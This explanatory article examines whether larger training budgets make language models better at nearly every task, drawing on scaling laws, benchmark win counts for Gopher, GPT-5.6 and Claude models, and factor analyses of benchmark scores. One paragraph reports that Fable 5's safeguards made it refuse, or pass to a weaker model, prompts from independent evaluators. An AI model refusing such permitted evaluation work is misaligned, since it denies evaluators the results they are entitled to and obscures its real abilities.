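# Do Larger Training Budgets Make AI Models Better at Nearly Every Task?

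## What it means for one model to dominate another

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can then also answer exam questions, translate, write code and do many other tasks. The training budget is the amount of computation its developer uses to train it. Models with larger budgets usually score higher on most tests, but it is less clear how close they come to improving on all of them. A larger budget might produce a model that is at least as good at every task and better at one or more, or one that improves on many tasks and gets worse at a few.

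The invented scores below compare a smaller model with a larger one on four tasks, with three possible sets of results for the larger model. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model: dominance | Larger model: near-uniform dominance | Larger model: trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Translation | 70 | 78 | 78 | 64 |
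| Coding | 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Trivia | 50 | 50 | 49 | 41 |

The larger model has the higher average in every column (at least 58, against the smaller model's 55), so the average alone cannot distinguish these outcomes. Four tasks are also too few for "near-uniform" to mean much. The term is better suited to comparisons over dozens or hundreds of tasks, where an evaluator can report the share of exceptions.

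### Size, data and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is its size. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main training run, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so worse predictions produce a higher loss. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

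Post-training then uses worked examples or rewards to shape how the model behaves. Afterwards, evaluators test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and usually report accuracy, the percentage of right answers.

Training compute is the total arithmetic in the training run. For a standard language model with N parameters and D training tokens, it comes to roughly

C ≈ 6ND.

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model uses about two to make its prediction, and the training procedure uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The approximation is good. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted all the operations for six models of 73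 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the formula's estimates.

A model's size and its training budget are different quantities, even if they rise together in many model families. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind's earlier Gopher has 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Gopher is therefore four times the size of Chinchilla but had about the same training budget.

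### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's loss from its size, its data or its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used form, which Rosenfeld and colleagues had introduced in 2020, and fitted it to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

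With those numbers, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla and 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher. Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by 0.03, but training on less text raises it by 0.09, so the smaller model, Chinchilla, has the lower loss.

Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, so a larger budget, sensibly divided between them, always lowers the loss the formula gives. With the best possible division, the loss above the floor is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β) (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments*). Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents make that power about −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

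If predicting text were the only task, this would nearly settle the question. But the loss is an average over all the tokens in a sample of text, and very few of those tokens have anything to do with, say, algebra or contract law. The average can therefore fall while a particular skill stays the same or gets worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a study that tried to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, reports smooth curves for the loss, but individual tasks that improve, level off or decline with scale.

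Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on just 18 of them, or 39%. Scores fell with scale on only some of the other 28. On others they jumped suddenly, wobbled or showed no trend. The details of a test also matter. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave an up-and-down curve in one group's experiments and a clean improvement in another's. The two groups' experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

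In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models with equal loss have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. This finding is useful for comparing designs, but it does not imply that a model with lower loss is stronger in every ability.

### Dominance and the trade-off frontier

Model X dominates model Y on a set of tasks if X scores at least as high as Y on every task and strictly higher on at least one. *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026), a comparison of models that outline bones and other structures in CT scans, applies the same definition to three measures of accuracy, one of which is better when lower. The models that no other model dominates form what economists and engineers call the Pareto front.

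The trade-off frontier applies the same idea to a single budget. It is the set of results from which no task can improve without another getting worse. A developer at the frontier can still move along it, for instance by training on more code and less French. A single model usually can't reach the ideal point, which is the list of the best scores reachable on each task separately at that budget. A larger budget pushes the frontier outwards, but whether a particular larger model dominates a particular smaller one also depends on which point on the new frontier its developer chose.

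Strict dominance is fragile, since a loss of even a tenth of a point on one task breaks it. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, distinguishes exact dominance from "material dominance", which requires a gain of at least 0.05 on one task but still allows no loss on any other.

Near-uniform dominance allows some losses, so a claim of it needs more detail about which tasks the evaluator counted, how many were exceptions, and how large the losses were. Losing on five of 100 tasks by half a point each is very different from doing far worse on those five.

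The number of tasks also matters, because adding a task can turn dominance into a trade-off but never the reverse. If a larger model had a 95% chance of winning on each task, independently of the others, it would have only about a 5% chance of winning on every task in a set of 57.

### How finely to cut the tasks, and how much is luck

Fifty-seven is the number of subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions that runs from astronomy to law. On MMLU as a whole, Chinchilla beat Gopher by 67.6% to 60.0%, which counts as dominance if MMLU is one task. Split by subject, Hoffmann and colleagues found Chinchilla better on 51, level on two and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. The same two models on the same questions now show near-uniform dominance. (Their budgets were about equal, so this illustrates the effect of cutting tasks finely and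 is no test of what a bigger budget does.)

The four losses ranged from 2.4 to 5 points, and chance could produce gaps of that size. MMLU has 14,042 questions, an average of about 246 per subject. For a model that gets 35% right on a subject of that size, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), gives about 6 points either way. Chance could also explain some of the narrow wins.

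Dominance almost disappears at the level of single assignments. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gave 16 models 223 workplace problems, such as judging an acquisition offer, without telling them what kind of problem each one was. The best model passed 27.9%. Of the problems that at least one of the top two models passed, both passed only 31.7%. On 44 problems, exactly one of the top eight models passed. The 16 models came from ten organisations, so their differences reflect training data and methods as well as budgets.

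Training also involves luck, because the parameters start from random values and the text arrives in a random order. Two runs with identical settings therefore give slightly different models. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. The standard deviation of accuracy across the runs was 0.21 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions), 0.57 on MMLU, 1.11 on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and 2.15 on COPA (100 questions). Two such runs would typically differ by around 3 points on COPA, even with the same budget.

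A model's score can vary even within one training run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 saved versions. When two models have close scores, stopping training slightly earlier or later could change which one scores higher.

Repeating every run would help, but few can afford to. Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, had one run per size because, according to *Pythia* (2023), using 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Larger models consistently beat smaller ones, except on tasks so hard that every size was close to guessing. Apart from two runs at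 the largest size, accuracy on whole tasks was also stable between runs, although repeat runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. This is fairly strong evidence that the general advantage of larger models is not due to luck, but it comes from very small models, and a one-point loss on one test remains hard to interpret.

### Three comparisons that get confused

When people say that bigger models are better, they conflate comparisons between two sizes in one model family, between a new model and an old one, and between a generalist and a specialist. Only the comparison within a family comes close to isolating the effect of the training budget.

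Pythia is a good case because every size trained on the same text. Developers of commercial families may give the sizes different data or different post-training. Van Duijn and colleagues note that fine-tuning on worked examples, some written by larger "teacher" models, matters most for small models. Part of a small model's score may therefore come from compute used to train a larger one.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because small models are much more sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer picks before training. When Lourie and colleagues sampled settings for small models, 7.9% came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes both sizes equally lightly will probably handicap the smaller one and overstate the benefit of the larger budget.

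A new model differs from an old one in nearly every way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year. A model's advantage over last year's could therefore owe as much to better methods as to a larger training budget. Sometimes methods matter more than compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute.

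A specialist model's whole training budget goes to one task, while a generalist's is split among several. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that fine-tuning often lets a small model outperform a much larger general one on a narrow task. This shows the benefit of concentrating training on one task, but it doesn't show whether a larger generalist would beat a smaller generalist on that task, which is the comparison relevant to dominance.

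### Compute spent while answering

Compute can also raise scores after training has ended. A model can use more of it on each question by writing out long chains of reasoning or making several attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a separate source of progress.

The computation a model uses to answer is easy to estimate, since producing a token takes only the two forward-pass operations per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 200 tokens uses about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations. A 7-billion-parameter model that reasons for 20,000 tokens uses ten times as many. If the small model does better, that is little evidence about training budgets, because it used so much more computation to answer. In a fair test, both models get the same amount of computation for answering, or evaluators at least report how much each one used.

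Developers deliberately use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model. The Chinchilla rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, to get a small model that is cheap to run. By the 6ND formula, that training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than was used to train the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

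## How often larger models win across many tasks

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) contains one of the largest and oldest direct counts, covering six models and 152 tasks. The largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, and the other five ranged from 44 million to 7.1 billion. All six trained on the same amount of English text from the same collection, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of size, though a few training settings, such as the learning rate, also changed with size. By the 6ND formula, Gopher used about 40 times as much training compute as the 7.1-billion-parameter model.

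Rae and colleagues compared Gopher on each of 152 tasks with whichever smaller model did best on that task, usually the one with 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher scored higher on 136 tasks, or 89%, and the same or lower on the other 16. Its score was up to 25% higher on 57 tasks and more than 25% higher on 79. These are relative gains, so going from 40% to 50% correct counts as a gain of 25%.

The method favored the smaller models in one respect, because Gopher had to beat the best of the five on each task. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four choices each, and none of the six models can do better than guess. Each would average 25%, give or take about 4 points, and the best of the five smaller models would typically get about 30%. Gopher would score highest only about one time in six. Some of the 16 exceptions may therefore be tasks that no model in the family could do.

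The count favours Gopher in another respect, because 20 of the 152 tasks measure how well a model predicts text. All six models were trained to do this, so a larger model is almost certain to win on those tasks. If none of the 16 exceptions is among those 20, the exception rate on the other 132 tasks is 12%.

The gains were also uneven, and were largest in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. Gopher got 71.6% right on a high-school reading comprehension exam, against 30.6% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model, and 52.7% against 16.8% on a test of recognising figures of speech. Much of the improvement seems to come from greater factual knowledge. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, larger models given only the claim were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from claims that the available evidence couldn't settle.

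Gopher did worse than a smaller model on Abstract Algebra, High School Mathematics and Temporal Sequences. In Temporal Sequences, a model reads an account of someone's day and must work out when they could have gone somewhere. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

Five years later, mathematics is one of the strongest subjects for AI models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and OpenAI reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. This doesn't quite refute the 2021 prediction, which was about scale alone, because newer models also go through much more post-training and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Still, a kind of task on which the larger model does worse in one generation can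 become a strength a few generations later.

All 152 tasks measured ability. In separate tests, Rae and colleagues found that larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text, although the effect levelled off at around 7.1 billion parameters. They found no consistent relation between size and gender bias. Including behaviour in the set of tasks would add at least one more exception to the count.

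Gopher won less often against other developers' language models, beating the best earlier one on 100 of 124 tasks (81%). Those models had different training data, and one of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, was nearly twice Gopher's size, so the 81% is much weaker evidence about training budgets than the 89% within Gopher's own family.

### Models released together in 2026

The newest counts come from the tables that developers publish when they release several models at once. In July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes Terra and Luna as smaller models but gives no parameter counts or training compute.

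Sol beat Luna on all 38 tests with clear scores for all three models. Sol beat Terra on 36, and Terra beat Luna on 35, with no ties. The larger models also did clearly better in mathematics, where Gopher had lost to smaller models. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol scored 83%, Terra 68.3% and Luna 58.5%.

Three of the five reversals were small, between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The two larger ones were on NanoGPT, where Terra scored 14.5% and Sol 9.69%, and on GraphWalks, where a model has to follow links through a network described in a very long prompt. Luna beat Terra 81.3% to 76.9% on GraphWalks with 256,000 tokens of text, but Terra led 71.2% to 51.2% with a million tokens.

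Both of Terra's wins over Sol came on tests of AI research work. Sol may have a real weakness there, but it won the other three comparisons in the same group, so the two losses could equally be chance.

Some of the wins are just as doubtful. Terra beat Luna by 0.1 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and by 1.2 points on GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, and under the standard formula a 1.2-point lead corresponds to winning 50.2% of them.

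The computation used for answering can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI tested Sol in a setting that runs four copies in parallel by default, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%. This 3.1-point gain is more than twice Sol's lead over Terra on the same test.

The 38 tests are also not independent of each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks the three models in the same order on its coding index, with scores of 80, 77 and 75. It builds that index from DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and a third test. OpenAI's table lists the index and also lists DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench separately, so good performance on those two tests counts twice.

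Even 38 fully independent tests could miss exceptions. If Luna were better than Sol at one task in 20, a random set of 38 tasks would include none of them about 14% of the time.

Two of Anthropic's current models show a similar pattern. The company markets Claude Fable 5.2 as its most capable generally available model for technical fields and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. The product page *Claude Fable 5.2* has 15 scores that allow a comparison between the two, and Fable scores higher on 14 of them. However, the page doesn't give the size or training compute of either model, so the reason for the gap is less clear.

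Three of the 14 winning scores belong to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is probably the same size as Fable 5.2. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the launch of the first Mythos and Fable pair, describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as identical apart from the safeguards on Fable. Without the three Mythos scores, Fable 5.2 wins 11 of 12.

Fable's single loss was on one of the two scores from AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Fable scored higher under a marking scheme, 66.1% to 61.2%, but Opus had the higher Elo rating, 1,800 to 1,785, which corresponds to winning about 52% of direct comparisons. Whether Fable dominates Opus on this set of tests therefore depends on whether the evaluator includes the Elo rating.

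| Comparison | Scores compared | Wins for the larger or higher-tier model | Ties and losses | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher against the best smaller model (2021) | 152 | 136 | 16 | Parameters and training tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol against Luna | 38 | 38 | 0 | That Luna is smaller |
| GPT-5.6 Sol against Terra | 38 | 36 | 2 | That Terra is smaller |
| GPT-5.6 Terra against Luna | 38 | 35 | 3 | Different "model sizes", without numbers |
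| Claude Fable or Mythos 5.2 against Opus 5.5 | 15 | 14 | 1 | Neither size nor compute |

On the same Anthropic page, the lower-tier Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1, the previous version of the higher-tier model, on 14 of the 15 scores. A newer model can evidently win as many scores as a higher-tier one, so winning 14 of 15 is not enough to show that a larger training budget was responsible.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because its safeguards led it to refuse some of their prompts or pass them to the less capable Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate to Opus 4.8 was 100%. A low score under these conditions may reflect the safeguards or Opus 4.8 more than Fable 5's own ability.

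OpenAI released another pair of models in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work, and Astra costs four times as much per token. Price is only a rough guide to size, and neither description is about training compute. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. A count of wins would include this result as a full win for Astra because it ignores the size of the lead.

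### Why an unpredictable curve can still rise

Release tables compare two or three models at a time. Researchers who track scores across many sizes and training runs find that improvement is much less regular. Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of tasks improve smoothly and predictably. This is compatible with win rates of around 90%, because a win rate measures only how often the larger model scores higher.

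A win rate depends only on which of two models scores higher. Lourie and colleagues wanted to know whether a simple formula describes the whole curve, so that a developer could use small models to forecast the score of a large one. The formula they looked for has the form

accuracy = a·e^(cL) + b,

where L is the model's loss on text held back from training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. If accuracy is plotted against e^(cL), a task that follows the formula gives a straight line. A task can depart a long way from that line and still favour the larger model every time.

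The largest Gopher model beat all the others on the high-school reading exam, though nobody could have predicted its score from those of the three smaller models. Guessing would give 25%. The model with 417 million parameters got 27.2% right, the one with 1.4 billion got 26.0%, and the one with 7.1 billion got 30.6%. The largest, with 280 billion, got 71.6%.

Lourie and colleagues call this sudden improvement breakthrough scaling, one of the five types of irregular curve they identified. Noisy curves can also rise overall, although a larger model may score below a slightly smaller one. Non-monotonic curves change direction, so the winner depends on which two sizes an evaluator compares. Only inverse scaling, where scores fall as models improve at predicting text, consistently favours the smaller model. On trendless tasks, the fifth type, either model could score higher. The split between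 the 61% of tasks with irregular curves and the other 39% therefore doesn't show how often larger models lose or win.

How often larger models win also depends on the range of models compared. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one group's results showed no trend with scale. Lourie and colleagues traced this to the models being too similar in loss. Another group's results covered a wider range and did show a trend. The GPT-5.6 scores fit this pattern, since all five reversals were between neighbouring sizes and none was between Sol and Luna. A large difference in budget should produce fewer exceptions than a small one, so Gopher's record also benefits from its fortyfold advantage in compute.

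Some of the disorder may come from poorly tuned small models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size. With four combinations per size, they could not see the scaling law for loss. It was clear with 64, but they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. This experiment measured loss, not task accuracy, but a badly tuned model would probably have erratic task scores too.

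Irregular curves can still be predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a small neural network that learned to forecast accuracy from 9,504 records of how a model's score on one task changed during training. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new training run and the model's loss on individual tokens, the network predicted the remaining scores. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve rising from chance to a ceiling, was off by an average of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true later loss. Many tasks evidently follow patterns that can be learned but don't fit one simple formula. The network also predicted which of two training set-ups would end up with the higher score, and was right 76.6% of the time.

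Most of the models in that study had at most a billion parameters, and the largest had 12 billion. Models of that size still score close to chance on many tasks, so the share of flat or erratic curves could be quite different among the much larger models that companies release today.

### How the choice of tests affects the count

A developer launching a larger, more expensive model has a reason to leave out tests on which its cheaper model does better. Suppose the larger model wins on 40 of 50 tests, and the developer publishes all 40 wins but only two of the ten losses. Readers would see a win rate of about 95%, when the true rate was 80%.

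No public record exists of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran but did not report, so outsiders can't correct for selective reporting. Three of the tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table are internal, so outsiders can't easily check them either. But the companies do publish some unfavorable results. OpenAI published both of Terra's wins over Sol, and Anthropic's table shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

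Tests that the developers did not choose offer a partial check. *When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) tested 13 models on building ontologies, which are formal maps of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. The models included the three GPT-5.6 versions and several from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, all given the same prompts and reference material. The effect of size varied between tasks and subjects, and larger models did not always score higher. Among the standard Qwen3.5 models, which ranged from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the largest gains came between 9 and 27 billion. The larger models improved mainly by giving fewer wrong answers, and less by finding more of the right ones.

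Models with 27 billion parameters beat much larger ones at assigning terms to categories. The larger models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest had 122 billion parameters but used only 10 billion at a time. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so the 27-billion-parameter models needed about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per token as the largest model. They therefore had the bigger training budget, unless the largest model trained on far more text. On another task, identifying which concepts are subtypes of others, the larger mixtures did best among the openly available models, so neither design was better on both tasks.

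This test is specialised and has only three tasks, so it can't show how often larger models lose in general. But it suggests that larger models' wins on nearly every task in release tables may not carry over to work that developers pay little attention to.

Many tests are also too easy to separate the best models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Sol scored 94.6%, Terra 92.9% and Luna 92.3%. Sol's lead over Terra amounts to three or four questions. Rae and colleagues noticed the same effect in 2021. Gopher made only modest gains on tests of common sense, largely because the smaller models were already doing well.

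Models can also quickly reach the maximum score on a test. On ExploitBench, which measures skill at exploiting software vulnerabilities, the three GPT-5.6 models scored 73.5%, 52.9% and 33.2%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. A still larger model can at best tie that score, even if it is much more skilled. Ties are consistent with dominance, but they hide further improvements and any new weaknesses that a harder test would reveal.

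On very hard tests, one model can get a win in the count even when both fail almost completely. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Terra scored 0.8% and Luna 0.18%, which counts as a win for Terra.

Even before a developer picks its tests, the benchmarks that remain popular will tend to be those on which newer and larger models do better. Companies have little reason to keep running a benchmark on which every new model gets about the same score, because it is not much use for showing progress or choosing between products. This selection probably affected Gopher's 152 tasks less, because 62 of them came from BIG-bench, a broad collection that included many unusual tasks. The exception rate was 10.5% on Gopher's tasks, compared with 4.4% (5 in 114) across the three GPT-5.6 comparisons. The lower rate could mean that larger models now win more consistently, or only that the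 tests in use have changed.

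## Why scores on different tests rise together

Larger models do better on most tests at once partly because scores on different tests tend to rise together. A model that does well on coding problems usually does well on mathematics and science questions too. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained it (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). Psychologists still argue about whether he was right, and AI researchers now have a similar argument about language models.

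### Rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the models on each test, takes the difference between each model's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

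Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on a coding test and C, A, B, D, E on a mathematics test. A and B each move by one place and C moves by two, so the squared differences in rank add up to 6 and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. This is a strong correlation, but neither A nor B is better than C on both tests, because C beats them both at mathematics.

Real scores give a similar figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common between any two. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category almost as well as its rank on one from the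 same category.

If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both tests about 77% of the time. Some of the individual correlations are also unreliable, since two unrelated tests taken by only five models would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds patterns across all the tests at once. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, usually rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. It then gives each test a weight, chosen so that the weighted total of a model's scores varies as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variation.) This weighted total is the first component. The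 second component is the weighted total that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

If scores on 12 tests were uncorrelated, each principal component would account for about a twelfth of the variance. If every pair of tests had the same correlation r, the first component would account for (1 + 11r)/12 of it, which is 75% when r is 0.73.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest were fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. Half is less than the correlations would suggest, possibly because Burnham had to fill many gaps in his table with estimates based on similar models.

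The second component was much weaker, and barely distinguishable from what random numbers would produce. Agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, had positive weights, while tests of vision and FrontierMath Tier 4 had negative weights. Burnham was unsure how to interpret this pattern until a colleague recognised it as "Claude". Burnham named the component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

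### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because so much of the variation lies along one dimension, Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares the idea to chess ratings, which can place both players and puzzles on one scale. In the original version, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes, the predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

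score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model rated 130 should score 27% and a model rated 150 should score 73%.

A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models don't need scores on the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

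According to Epoch AI, the current version uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian method that also estimates the uncertainty in each value. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

The index can't be used as evidence that one model is better than another on every benchmark, because its formula assumes this. On any benchmark with a positive slope, the formula predicts a higher score for the model with the higher C. Real exceptions appear only as gaps between predicted and actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explained 81% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test,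 while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have an index of 160 for mathematics but 155 overall, so it does better on mathematics tests than expected from its overall index. Another model with an overall index of 157 could still be worse at mathematics than the first.

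### One underlying ability or many

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

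Either explanation would produce strong correlations. Suppose skill at law and skill at chess have nothing in common, but every developer spends half its budget on each. Developers with larger budgets will have models that are better at both, so the two scores will correlate strongly.

AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. By contrast, early large language models, trained mostly to predict text from the web, beat specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks.

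An intermediate explanation comes from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that mental tests could correlate because each draws on many small processes and any two tests share some of them. For example, reading a question carefully and keeping track of several facts would help a model on almost any benchmark. Scores could then show a general factor without any single ability behind it.

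If test scores reflect one underlying ability, a larger training budget almost automatically produces a model that is better at nearly every task. If they reflect many separate abilities, the developer must also spend enough of the extra money on each one to get that result.

Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in how heavily developers spend on specialised training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. But they might buy this material even if training for one industry also helped with others.

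Researchers could test the explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the general component, that would be evidence for a single ability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Burnham also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark. Experiments that train similar models on different mixtures of tasks avoid these problems, because they directly measure whether practice at one task improves performance on another.

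### Why studies disagree about the number of factors

Many researchers use factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis but separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. They have found between one and eight factors, depending on the data and method.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on each of 12 Artificial Analysis benchmarks. Zhu kept only factors stronger than those random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, against 1.79 for random numbers. The second had 0.91, against 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data also came from Artificial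 Analysis, so it only partly confirms Zhu's result.

This kind of test can miss a real but weak ability. Zhu also tried to predict scores on four tests of professional and agentic work, each time using the other 11 tests. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors improved predictions only with linear methods. Decision-tree methods, which were less accurate, did better with the average.

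*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that two factors explained more than 90% of the variance in the largest complete parts of a table of public scores. A program using these two factors could fill in missing scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

At the other extreme, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment. They used a looser rule for keeping factors than Zhu did. They also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, and Zhu notes that this kind of assumption spreads shared variation across artificially separate dimensions. Their eight factors are therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

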